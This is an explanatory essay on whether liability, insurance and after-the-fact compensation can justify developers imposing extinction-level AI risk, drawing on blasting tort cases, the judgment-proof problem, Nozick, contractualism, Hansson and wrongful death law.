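# Compensation, liability and insurance as justifications for catastrophic AI risk

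## How liability and insurance license risky activity

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm to others, usually by paying money. Liability insurance shifts that payment to an insurer in exchange for a regular premium. Together they help make dangerous activity acceptable. A construction firm may use explosives near houses, and a utility may run a nuclear reactor near a town, although few of the neighbours agreed to it. Part of the usual justification is that anyone who gets hurt will receive redress, which is anything victims receive afterwards to make up for the harm.

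The independent researcher Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that many experts believe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will sooner or later pose risks that no insurer could cover, including human extinction. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. If redress is part of what makes it permissible to endanger strangers, people who build such systems need some other justification, or need to show that redress matters less than it seemed to.

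### A blasting company beside a village

Suppose a company blasts rock for a road next to a village, and a villager then finds a crack in their basement floor. Whether the villager gets compensation depends on the liability rule the local courts apply.

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the villager must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, that this failure caused the damage, and that the damage resulted in a loss. A company that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, and the villager bears the cost. Under strict liability, the company owes the money even if it took reasonable care, though the villager must still prove that the blasting cracked the floor, rather than age or ground water. A villager who wins under either rule receives compensatory damages, the sum a court orders an injurer to pay to make up for the victim's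 loss. If the company has liability insurance, the insurer pays, up to the policy limit.

In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which appears in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, a family sued a contractor that had set off more than a hundred blasts, the closest about 100 feet from their home. The basement floor had dropped by as much as three inches. Six blasts had slightly exceeded federal vibration guidelines, but the family's own engineer testified that a house on loose fill could suffer damage even from blasts within them. If care cannot remove the danger, a negligence rule leaves the neighbours paying for damage from somebody else's project, so Maine's highest court dropped the negligence requirement it had kept since 1950. At least 41 states had some form of strict liability for blasting by then. The court sent the case back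 to decide whether this blasting was "abnormally dangerous".

The majority added that the change to strict liability should not greatly raise costs, because Maine already required $500,000 of liability insurance for an explosives permit. Chief Justice Saufley dissented on strict liability, objecting that the majority had no evidence of how the new rule would affect insurance costs and jobs.

The New York Court of Appeals stated the underlying reasoning more directly in an earlier case, *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969). In 1962 tunnel contractors had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn and wrecked it. Since 1893 New York had generally required proof of negligence in such cases, on the ground that the growth of towns depends on owners' freedom to improve their land. The court answered that Spano had never asked anyone to stop blasting. The question was who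 should bear the cost, and the court saw no reason to let a blaster impose the risk on neighbours "without assuming responsibility therefor". Instead of prohibiting the blasting, the law gives the owner a claim for the damage (the trial court had awarded some $4,400), so the city can build its tunnel without anyone having to find out whether the owner would have agreed.

Strict liability applies to fewer activities than this reasoning suggests. American courts mostly reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), an economist at Harvard Law School, criticises this restriction because it exempts hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. Much risky activity therefore goes ahead under the negligence rule, which doesn't require injurers to pay compensation if they were careful.

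### Consent first, or payment afterwards

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers their standard terms for the difference between asking people first and paying them later. An "entitlement" is the interest that the state backs when two interests conflict, such as one person's wish for a quiet house and another's wish to blast nearby. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may destroy the entitlement if they pay a value set by the state, even if the holder objects that the price is too low.

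Under a property rule, the blasting company would need every household's consent before the first charge, and one household could block the road or hold out for most of the profit. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the problem with 1,000 parcels of land, each worth $8,000 to its owner, which a town values at $10 million as a park. Everybody could gain from a sale, but it may still fail because each owner has a reason to hide the true figure and ask for more. Accidents are worse, since people would have to negotiate in advance with everyone they might injure for the right to knock off an arm or a leg. The law accepts payment afterwards largely because obtaining consent beforehand is too expensive. This payment is not based on the victim's own valuation, and Calabresi and Melamed concede that someone who has lost a leg can always plausibly deny that they would have sold it at the offered price.

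They also describe a rule of inalienability, under which the state forbids a transaction even between willing parties. One of their grounds for it is that some harms cannot be measured with acceptable objectivity, and a liability rule needs a figure for damages. They observe that a law which leaves victims to bear their own losses has sided with the injurer, who may then cause the harm without paying for it. A liability rule has the same effect when the damages can never be collected.

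### The two jobs of compensation

Payment after a harm fully compensates the victim, and this compensation is what is supposed to justify the risk. It also makes injurers careful, because people who expect to pay for harm try to limit it.

A policy can achieve either compensation or deterrence without the other. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, treats victims' uncompensated losses and injurers' weak incentives as separate problems with partly separate remedies. A public fund that repaired cracked floors would help the villagers but leave the company as careless as before. Trout proposes nearly the reverse for AI. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the fee would rise with the risk. This could make developers more careful, and the revenue could support safety research, but none of it could compensate victims of extinction. The legal scholar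 Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, defends liability mainly as a way to reduce catastrophic risk and distinguishes this from compensating those harmed.

A lower chance of catastrophe is worth having, but it is not redress for the people harmed if one occurs. If a company defends its blasting by promising to pay nearby villagers for damage and then pays the treasury instead, the villagers' houses may be safer, but the company has broken the promise it used to justify the blasting.

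### The argument in numbered form

The case against relying on redress to justify a risk of extinction runs as follows.

1. People may impose serious risks on others without their consent partly because those who suffer harm will receive redress.
2. Redress requires a loss that payment can make up for, a victim or heir to receive the payment, a court and a payer to deliver it, and a sum within somebody's means.
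3. Human extinction would leave none of these in place.
4. Conclusion: redress cannot help to justify imposing a risk of human extinction, and anyone who imposes one needs a justification that stands without it.

Most of the dispute is over premise 1. Philosophers disagree about whether payment can ever make it right to endanger someone without asking, and the law varies, since a careful injurer is not liable under negligence rules. A defender of AI development could reply that precautions, low probabilities and shared benefits are what justify risky activities, and that compensation only addresses the harm afterwards. The blasting cases count somewhat against this reply, because courts turned to strict liability for dangers that care cannot remove, and Weil argues that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. The conclusion still leaves open that a very small risk of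 extinction, or one to which people had somehow consented, might be permissible on other grounds.

### Four ways for compensation to fail

Premise 3 bundles together several different failures, and large disasters do not all share them. Imagine that the company's explosives store blows up.

- **No sum equals the loss.** A child dies. A court can award the parents money, but nobody supposes that the award is worth as much to them as the child.
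- **No victim or heir survives.** A whole family dies and leaves no relative to bring a claim.
- **No court or payer survives.** The disaster destroys the company and its insurer, or the courts stop working.
- **The sum exceeds anyone's means.** The damage comes to far more than the company's assets and its insurance policy together.

The first two make a harm uncompensable, meaning that no payment can make up for it. The last two make a risk uninsurable, because nobody could pay or no court could enforce payment. The table compares extinction with the financial losses from a trillion-dollar disaster.

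| Failure | $1 trillion of financial losses, with survivors | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No sum equals the loss | No, money can replace money | Yes |
| No victim or heir survives | No | Yes |
| No court or payer survives | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The sum exceeds anyone's means | Very likely, for the firm and its insurers | Yes, since no means remain |

The middle column simplifies what a real disaster would involve, since people would probably die and no sum would equal their families' loss. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) describes catastrophes in which people and courts survive, but the damages would bankrupt the companies responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Spreading the damages over several defendants would help only a little; in reply to a reader, Weil puts the gain at less than a factor of ten. A government might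 step in, since it can tax and borrow from the survivors, but Trout points out that governments, too, are unable to pay in the face of existential risks. More capital could therefore reduce the shortfall from trillion-dollar losses, but no amount would bring redress after extinction.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay a court award in full. Such an injurer has no reason to fear the part it cannot pay. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

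The effect on safety is easiest to see through expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In an example from Weil, a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $2 billion. Suppose the blasting company has $1 million in assets and no insurance. Each year there is a 1-in-100 chance of an explosion that would do $10 million of damage, and a better storage bunker, costing $50,000 a year, would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000. The bunker would reduce expected harm by $90,000 a year, from $100,000 to $10,000, which is more than it costs. But because the company can lose no more than its $1 million, the bunker would reduce its own expected payment by only $9,000, from $10,000 to $1,000, so the company will not buy it.

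In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *L* the loss and *y* the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. An injurer under strict liability who considers only average costs minimises *x + p(x)y*, which generally leads to too little care when *y* is smaller than *L*. The same shortfall in assets can also lead to too much blasting. A contract worth $30,000 a year would look profitable to the company, although the full cost of the work, counting the bunker and the remaining expected harm, is at least $60,000.

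A negligence rule reduces the problem because a company that takes proper care is not liable for the accident. With $5.2 million in assets, the company would still refuse to build the bunker under strict liability, because the bunker would cut its expected liability by only $46,800, which is less than the bunker costs. Under negligence it would build the bunker, because the saving rises to $52,000, which is more than the cost.

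Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem. A fair premium for full cover without the bunker would be $100,000, and if the company has only $1 million, 90% of that premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. Compulsory cover works better if the insurer can check for the bunker, because building it then lowers the premium by $90,000, so the company builds it. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover leaves the company with nothing at stake, and in Shavell's model it takes no care at all. Regulators could instead admit only companies with large assets, but Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such a rule may wrongly exclude some poorer companies. Compulsory cover also requires an insurer with enough capital to pay the claim.

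If humanity went extinct, no court could enforce any payment, however rich the company, which is why Trout speaks of an "extreme judgment-proof problem". The developers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but liability gives them no additional reason to protect everyone else.

### The value of a statistical life

The bunker calculation counted only damage in dollars. To include deaths, regulators use the value of a statistical life, a dollar amount for preventing one death. They derive it from what people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical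 life for that group.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The name misleads people because the figure is a price for reductions in risk. The department's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) cautions that it is "not the valuation of life as such".

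If blasting adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 500 villagers, the expected number of deaths is 0.0005, and removing the risk is worth about $7,100. A regulator can use that figure to decide, before any harm occurs, which precautions to require. It is not the award a bereaved family receives. Because it is based on small changes in risk, it is also a poor guide to what anyone would accept to face a large chance of death.

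## Nozick's rule that risks may be imposed if victims are paid

Nozick's libertarian book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known philosophical treatment of the idea that payment can make it permissible to endanger strangers. Nozick holds that a state violates individual rights if it does much more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. Even this minimal state must stop some people from doing dangerous things, and in chapter 4 Nozick asks when it may. One of the three options he considers is to let people impose a risk if they will pay whoever gets hurt. Later writers often present this as Nozick's rule, but he is unsure how widely it applies.

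### Boundaries and full compensation

Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary around them, which others may cross with that person's consent. If a villager agrees to let the blasting company crack the basement floor, the company does no wrong. The hard question is whether others may cross without consent if they pay compensation, or may not cross at all.

Payment means "full compensation", which leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. If a cracked floor is as bad for the villager as losing $5,000, $5,000 is full compensation. Nozick tentatively assumes a reasonably prudent victim, so the company would not owe extra for damage the villager could easily have limited.

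Nozick rejects two simple policies. One would allow every boundary crossing that comes with full compensation, and the other would punish every crossing the victim did not agree to beforehand.

### Why payment is not always enough

Some injurers are never caught. Nozick observes that the prospects for deterrence are poor when *p(C + D + E) < (1 − p)G*, where *p* is the chance of catching the injurer, *C* is the compensation, *D* is the distress of arrest and trial, *E* is the cost of the investigation and trial, and *G* is the gain from the act. Suppose someone can save $1,000 by dumping rubble on a neighbour's field, would lose $1,500 if caught, and has a one-in-three chance of being caught. The expected cost is $500 and the expected gain is about $667, so dumping pays unless the law adds a penalty.

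Full compensation also divides the gains unfairly. Suppose the blasting company would pay up to $20,000 for the right to crack the floor and the villager would accept $5,000 or more. Any price between the two would leave both better off. If the company may crack the floor first and pay full compensation later, it pays $5,000 and keeps the whole surplus of $15,000. Nozick sees no reason why one side should always get the whole surplus. He contrasts full compensation with "market compensation", the price the two would have reached by bargaining beforehand, and adds that the best way to discover that price is to let them bargain.

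Nozick's most original argument is that people can fear an injury even when they expect to be fully compensated for it. If you heard that someone broke an arm outside a neighbour's house and collected $2,000, you might think them lucky. But if a stranger told you that they might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if they did, you would spend the month afraid. Offering $500 more than full compensation would not help, because people fear the broken arm itself, whatever they think of the arm and the money together. Other losses do not cause this fear, so a car owner who expects full payment for a borrowed car need not worry.

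A system of paid assaults would therefore frighten many people who are never attacked, and no particular attacker would owe them compensation. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding such acts. He concedes that this explanation would be shallow if people who grew up among random assaults got used to them.

In a few lines on page 71, Nozick lists further objections to allowing boundary crossings with compensation. Such crossings use people as means, and people know that others may upset their plans at any time. Some injuries may not be compensable. For those that are, he asks how the person who causes the injury can know that the payment "won't be beyond his means", and whether anyone could insure against that. He says slightly more about uncompensable injuries on pages 65 and 66, where he points out that a policy of allowing an act only if the victim is compensated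 in effect disallows the act when nobody can provide compensation. He then sets the matter aside as difficult.

### Why consent is not always required

Banning every boundary crossing without consent would expose people to punishment for accidents, however good their intentions. Consent can also be impossible to get, because nobody knows which passer-by a falling rock will hit or, in Nozick's example, because the person is in a monastery under a vow of silence. A ban would then prevent acts whose benefits are large enough to cover compensation for the harm they do.

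The most efficient policy would allow any act that causes no fear whenever getting consent first would cost more than arranging compensation afterwards. Nozick thinks this too generous, because a small saving in negotiating costs is a poor reason to override somebody's rights. He says the benefits must be "great enough", but admits that this is little help without some social mechanism for deciding when they are. He does establish that people may act without consent and pay later only if consent is impossible or very expensive to get, though meeting this condition is not enough to make an act permissible.

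### The search for a threshold

Nozick's discussion of risk (pages 73 to 78) begins with acts that are each too safe to frighten anyone but that together cause alarm. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which to allow. Nozick remarks that trains and mines can endanger a passer-by as much as forced Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Society might allow the trains and forbid the roulette because it values the trains more, but people without a government have no institution entitled to make that choice.

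He then asks how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be for imposing that risk not to be a violation itself. One proposal is that an act violates your rights if its expected harm to you reaches a fixed value. Suppose the value is $10. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 of damage has an expected harm of $5, so the company may impose it. But stealing $5 has the same expected harm, and the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Lowering the value to a penny would forbid a one-in-a-million chance of $20,000 of damage, which has an expected harm of two cents. Nozick finds no principled way to set the value. He suggests that a theory might start from something other than probability, but reports that nobody has produced a satisfactory one.

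That leaves three ways to treat a risky act:

- **Prohibit it**, and punish it even if nobody gets hurt.
- **Pay those harmed**, and allow the act on that condition.
- **Pay everyone exposed**, whether or not the harm occurs.

Paying everyone exposed makes most sense if being put at risk is itself a boundary crossing. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend a later theory of this kind, by the philosopher David McCarthy, on which people are liable for imposing the risk itself. Nozick thinks paying everyone exposed is fair but enormously cumbersome. He compares it with the legal philosopher Charles Fried's proposal that everyone may impose normal risks of death on everyone else without payment. That is cheaper to administer, but a child who dies from such a risk never gets to use the same freedom to impose risks on others.

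Death is the hardest case. If no payment can compensate for it, Nozick writes, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who faces the risk. He also describes how a market could do this. Suppose the law awards $5 million to the estate of anyone killed by blasting, and each villager faces a one-in-a-million chance of being killed. A villager could sell the right to that award for up to $5 to a company that buys many such rights, and spend the money while alive. The person who dies still isn't fully compensated, but each villager might find the arrangement reasonable beforehand.

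This passage matters for the argument about extinction because Nozick accepts that death cannot be compensated but does not conclude that nobody may impose a risk of it. Instead, he looks for someone else to compensate, at an earlier time.

### A developer who risks extinction

We can check Nozick's conditions against a hypothetical AI developer whose next training run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The probability is invented.

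The developer meets the condition that consent be impractical to obtain. Everybody is a potential victim, so the developer knows whom to ask, but asking 8 billion people would be very costly and infants cannot answer. To proceed without consent, the developer would still have to show that the benefits are great enough, and no mechanism exists through which those at risk could decide whether they are.

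It is unclear whether Nozick's argument from fear counts against imposing catastrophic AI risks. He notes that a low probability may dissipate the fear, and many people may not be afraid of a 1 in 10,000 chance. If twenty developers each took that chance, more people might be afraid, though no single developer would have caused the fear. His argument concerns people who remain afraid even though they know they will be fully compensated, and nobody threatened with extinction has that assurance.

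Compensation cannot work when the harm is extinction. The developer owes nothing if the run goes well and has nobody left to pay if it goes badly, so it can promise to compensate the victims knowing it will never have to pay. Adding a penalty would not help, because there is no chance of catching the injurer.

Paying everyone exposed is at least possible, because they are alive. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $14.2 million. At that rate, compensating people for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would cost about $1,420 per person, or some $480 billion for the U.S. population alone. These payments would be less than market compensation for anyone who would have held out for more, and people who would refuse at any price would still be exposed without their consent.

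Nozick's market in death awards is not a cheaper way to compensate people for the risk of extinction. A company will pay for the right to an award only if it expects to collect, and it could not collect after extinction, so the right is worth nothing today. People also could not pool their exposure payments for the eventual victims, because extinction would destroy the pool too.

The remaining option is prohibition, which Nozick thinks sometimes requires compensation. If a society forbids an epileptic to drive, it takes away something nearly everyone does, so those who gain safety owe that person compensation for the disadvantage. But if a manufacturer wants to use an unusually dangerous process when other profitable ones exist, the neighbours may stop it without owing compensation. An AI developer with safer products to sell looks much more like the manufacturer. Nozick admits, however,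 that the result depends on how one describes the act, since using the dangerous process is also a way of "earning a living", which everyone may do.

### Whether compensation can justify a risk in advance

In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, the philosopher Hayenhjelm rejects the simple rule, which she attributes to Nozick more firmly than his text supports. She separates the harm an act causes from the wrong it does. Replacing a stolen bicycle makes up for the loss but does not address the theft itself, by which the thief also told the owner that their rights could be ignored.

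Hayenhjelm's example is a student dining club that wrecked restaurants after its annual dinners and paid generously for the damage. The club kept doing this for years, so the money can hardly have expressed regret. By contrast, a child who breaks an antique gramophone might offer the owner a collection of seashells. The shells do not cover the damage, but they show that the child is sorry and will not do it again. Hayenhjelm calls this "apologetic compensation" and argues that it can right a wrong.

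Someone who announces a risk and promises to pay cannot offer that kind of compensation, because they intend to go ahead and so do not regret the act. Their offer is closer to the club's cheque. Hayenhjelm quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that compensation then becomes "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

She also denies that people consent to a risk just because the payment would leave them indifferent. A voter who has read only one candidate's policies might prefer that candidate today, but nobody else may cast their vote on that basis, because they have a right to decide when they know enough. Similarly, if a developer surveyed the public and found that most people would accept a small risk of extinction for $1,420, it still wouldn't have anyone's permission to impose that risk.

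On this account, compensation still has two smaller uses. It can persuade people to give actual consent, and it can even out burdens, as when a country pays those who live closest to a nuclear plant that everyone has agreed to build. Hayenhjelm also treats exposing people to an avoidable risk as a wrong separate from any injury. A developer that risked everyone's lives but harmed no one could therefore still owe them compensation as a form of apology, though owing it would not have made the risk permissible.

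### Judging a risk before the harm or after it

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism calls an act wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each objection must come from a single individual, so a million people's mild headaches do not add up to an objection stronger than one person's objection to dying. The theory was built for known outcomes, and its defenders disagree about how to apply it to risks.

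Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Ten million people like Jeb live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris. Before any harm occurs, Jeb's objection is to a tiny risk, and the travellers' interest in flying outweighs it. But someone will almost certainly lose an arm, and that person's objection counts in full when judged after the harm.

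Suppose $500,000 would make up for the loss of Jeb's arm. Airlines could pay that amount to each person hit, or they could pay $0.50 to everyone under the flight paths and nothing further to those who are hit. Both schemes have the same expected value to each resident, so a contractualist who judges them before the harm has no ground for preferring the first. If the small payment rises to $1, the contractualist should expect a risk-neutral resident to choose the second. Jeb would then lose his arm and receive nothing beyond the dollar he had already been paid, a result Endörfer calls callous.

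He considers several replies. One is that others may have a duty to help Jeb anyway. If that duty stops at a lift to hospital, the callousness remains. If it extends to $500,000 of help, then judging after the harm would also allow air travel, and judging beforehand would lose its main advantage. Another reply is that residents may fear going without compensation or dislike gambles, but a somewhat larger advance payment (Endörfer suggests $10,000) could settle both complaints. Paying everyone $0.50 and the injured $500,000 does not solve the problem, because a sure $1 has the same expected value.

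The objection has less force against a risk of extinction. Leaving Jeb with a dollar is callous because others could easily have done more, but extinction leaves no victims for a richer or kinder society to neglect. The important question is whether the risk is permissible when no compensation is available, and Endörfer's own view gives an unexpected answer.

On the view that judges practices after the harm, a practice that causes uncompensable harm is wrong if somebody is nearly certain to suffer it and those who benefit have much less at stake. If 8 billion people each face an independent 1-in-10,000 risk of death, about 800,000 of them will die, and the view condemns imposing that risk unless the benefits are comparable to lives. If the same risk comes from a single event that kills everybody or nobody, each person's danger is unchanged, but there is a 99.99 per cent chance that nobody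 dies. The harm is then far from certain, so the prohibition does not apply. Endörfer leaves open how contractualists should discount unlikely burdens below the threshold of near-certainty. He also gives a looser test, on which a harm is foreseeable once each of *n* people faces a chance of about 1 in *n*, and extinction easily meets it. The two tests therefore agree about independent deaths but disagree about extinction. They would agree about extinction too if the risk were repeated often enough, since after 30,000 independent runs at these odds the chance of extinction would be about 95 per cent.

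A developer might also try to justify the risk by the lives its system would save. Endörfer holds that ambulances may speed, although they sometimes kill pedestrians, if more people would die when ambulances had to obey the speed limit. A similar argument could apply to an AI system that cured common diseases, though contractualists disagree about whether the number of people saved may decide between equally strong individual claims.

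### Consent and the problem of paralysis

If payment cannot justify a risk, the natural alternative is to require consent, but this leads to what philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk. If everyone has a right against all such risks, nobody may drive to work or light a stove without permission from the whole neighbourhood. A research project at Stockholm University finds neither a ban on all risky acts nor a policy of paying afterwards entirely satisfactory. It cites the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that a right against risk would need a threshold, a line that Nozick could not draw.

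*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) also argues that requiring actual consent would bring society to a stalemate, because you could veto my driving in your town and I could veto your coal stove. Hansson thinks hypothetical consent doesn't solve the problem, because people who handle uncertainty differently would not agree on which risks to accept.

The objection that forbidding risks would paralyze ordinary life is weaker when the risk is extinction. It is strongest for activities that everybody needs, and most people don't need to train a frontier AI model. A rule that stopped one company from risking extinction would still allow driving and cooking. But it could not forbid every conceivable chance of extinction, since few researchers can show that their work carries none. The rule would still need a threshold, and it would be just as difficult to decide where to set it.

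### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. It is not enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because that would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. Requiring every act to benefit each person it exposes is too strict, since your neighbours gain nothing from your driving. People can, however, exchange permissions, as when you let me drive near you in return for being allowed to drive near me.

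The things exchanged need not be of the same kind. For example, one factory slightly pollutes your air to make a product you do not use, while another, far away, makes something you do use and pollutes the air of people who buy the first factory's goods. Everybody can be better off as a result. But a society might also give one class safe jobs and another class dangerous ones, leaving the workers in danger only marginally better off than they would be alone. Hansson therefore adds fairness to his criterion, under which nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

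The rule no longer requires compensation. It could permit a small risk of extinction if the risk were part of a system that benefited everyone exposed to it and gave each of them a fair share. The developer would have to justify the training run to each individual. This would be easy for its customers and shareholders, but harder for a subsistence farmer who has never used a computer or an 85-year-old who will not live to see the promised medicines. Pointing to large gains for humanity as a whole would not be enough.

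Hansson also questions the use of expected deaths. Minimising expected deaths is a sensible policy for seat belts because chance averages out over thousands of accidents. That reason doesn't apply to a rare event taken alone, and Hansson notes that some extreme effects, such as a nuclear war, would never average out, even if every human decision followed the same policy. Treating a 1-in-10,000 chance of 8 billion deaths as equivalent to 800,000 deaths therefore requires a different argument.

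### People who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later, but none of these views naturally counts those people as victims. Nozick's full compensation compares how well off a person is with how well off that person would have been, and someone who never exists has no position to compare. Hayenhjelm's repair requires a person who was wronged. On either version of contractualism, a complaint has to belong to someone who would bear a burden, and Hansson's rule protects people exposed to the risk. A child born after the training run but before the catastrophe is different, since that child would live and then be killed. Those who think the loss of all future generations is the worst part of extinction need an argument that doesn't rest on these accounts of what people owe to victims.

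### From "cannot be compensated" to "may not be imposed"

The argument that nobody may impose a risk because nobody could compensate its victims works only if the ability to pay for the harm is a necessary condition for imposing the risk. If that ability is merely sufficient, a risk whose victims could not be compensated might still be justified on other grounds.

| View | What can make a risk permissible | A risk of extinction |
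|---|---|---|
| Nozick, paying those harmed | Full compensation afterwards | Not permissible on this basis |
| Nozick, paying everyone exposed | Payment to each person for the risk | Possibly permissible, at a very high price |
| Hayenhjelm | Consent, or other grounds apart from payment | Undecided by the lack of compensation |
| Contractualism, before the harm | Benefits that outweigh each person's small risk | Permissible if small enough |
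| Endörfer, after the harm | Compensation, or no near-certain victim | Uncertain, as the harm is unlikely |
| Hansson | A fair system that benefits each person exposed | Permissible only if everyone gains fairly |

Only Nozick's option of paying those harmed directly justifies the step, and Nozick does not claim that it is the only option. Endörfer comes close to claiming this for harms that are nearly certain. Other writers would further weaken the link between a missing payment and wrongdoing. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the observation that some risks need consent and others do not, and that harm creates a duty to compensate in at least some cases. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* presents two arguments against the popular thesis that infringing someone's right creates a duty to compensate them. If those arguments are correct, a missing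 payment is weak evidence that an act was wrong.

Requiring the ability to pay in every case would forbid extinction risks, but it would also forbid many other risks, because ordinary deaths cannot be compensated either. It is more defensible to conclude that a developer who cannot compensate victims must obtain consent or show that the risk is part of a fair bargain for each person who bears it. On the views of Hayenhjelm and Hansson, the developer would have to do this even if compensation were possible.

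## Wrongful death law, where the victim cannot be paid

When one person's carelessness kills another, no payment can compensate the person who died. Judges and legislatures have therefore had to decide whether anyone else should receive money, and for which losses.

### Claims that died with the victim

Medieval English judges treated a claim for injury as personal, so it ended if either the victim or the wrongdoer died before trial. A separate rule stopped relatives from suing for their own losses from the death. Lord Ellenborough stated this rule in *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), where he held, without citing authority or giving reasons, that nobody could bring a civil claim over a person's death.

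The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moragne v. States Marine Lines* (1970) traces the rule that relatives could not sue over a death to English felony law. Every intentional or negligent killing was once a felony in England, and the Crown executed felons and took their property, which left a bereaved family with nobody to sue and no assets to claim. On this account, the rule began because nobody was left to pay, not because judges thought no sum could equal a life. American courts generally adopted the rule even though Americans did not forfeit their property for a felony, most likely because the rule was old, the Court thought. A few of those courts mentioned a "repugnance" to putting a price on human life. Another of the Court's opinions, on Justia, notes grave doubts about the felony explanation and mentions an old doctrine that nobody could put a money value on a freeman's life. The belief that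 money cannot compensate for death may therefore have played some part.

Moragne was a longshoreman who died while working on a ship in Florida waters. His widow wanted to sue under maritime law, which still followed the old rule against suing over a death. The court let her sue because it found nothing in ordinary notions of justice to excuse a wrong merely because it was serious enough to kill.

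### Lord Campbell's Act

On land, legislatures had changed the rule long before. Railway deaths angered the British public from the 1830s, and inquest juries began to punish railway companies with deodands, an ancient forfeiture of the object that caused a death. After a crash at Sonning Cutting in 1841, one jury initially set the deodand at £1,000. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and gave families a claim for damages instead. The preamble to the *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, usually known as Lord Campbell's Act, calls it "oftentimes right and expedient" that the wrongdoer should pay.

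England's Fatal Accidents Act of 1846 required juries to award damages in proportion to the injury but didn't say how to measure it. Six years later an English court limited the award to the family's financial loss, and American states copied both the act and the limit. Lens (2020), in *Children, Wrongful Death, and Punitive Damages*, notes that the old rule, which allowed no claim for a death, had given wrongdoers an incentive to kill their victims rather than injure them. The new claims reduced that incentive but did not remove it.

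### What the law pays for now

Most American states now have two kinds of statute. A survival statute lets the estate pursue the dead person's own claim, but usually only for losses suffered between the injury and the death. A wrongful death statute lets close relatives sue for their own losses.

Suppose a rock from the blasting company's site hits a 40-year-old villager, who dies in hospital two days later. The villager earned $60,000 a year, spent $20,000 of it on personal needs and supported a family with the rest, and would have worked for another 25 years. If the company is liable, damages in the United States usually work as follows.

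| Loss | Who can claim | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bills, pain and lost wages during the two days | The estate | Yes |
| $40,000 a year of support for 25 years | Relatives | Yes, up to $1 million before discounting to present value |
| The villager's companionship | Relatives | In most states, often up to a cap |
| Grief | Relatives | In a minority of states |
| The decades of life the villager lost | The estate, if anyone | In very few states |

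States differ on whether to compensate families for lost companionship and grief. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), which opposes wider liability, quotes an American Law Institute draft that finds a clear trend towards more compensation, though most states still pay nothing for grief. New York is one of only a few states that count economic loss alone, according to AP's *New York governor vetoes change to wrongful death statute* (2023). The governor worried that a broader law would raise insurance premiums and strain public hospitals. The insurance trade group Big I New York reports that she vetoed an expansion for the fourth time at the end of 2025. Alabama awards only punitive damages for wrongful death.

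When a child is killed, an economic measure of damages lets the parents claim the money they expected the child to contribute before adulthood, minus the cost of raising the child. Lens explains that this made some sense in the nineteenth century, when children worked and perhaps one American infant in six died before its first birthday. Today the sum is usually zero, so the parents get only whatever their state allows for the lost relationship.

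Courts generally hold that people can recover damages for lost enjoyment of life only if they are aware of the loss, which excludes people who have died. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1979, ruling that only a living person can recover damages for "life's amenities", according to UMSL's *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic Damages*.

A few states allow damages for the victim's own loss of life. In *Castro v. Melchor* (2018), the Hawaii Supreme Court upheld an award to the estate of a viable fetus for the enjoyment of life it would have had. Connecticut courts have asked juries to value "death itself" as well as lost enjoyment, which the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2019) criticises as paying for the same loss twice. The added damages may make injurers more careful, but they go to the heirs through the estate and so do not compensate the person who died.

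### Why it can be cheaper to kill than to injure

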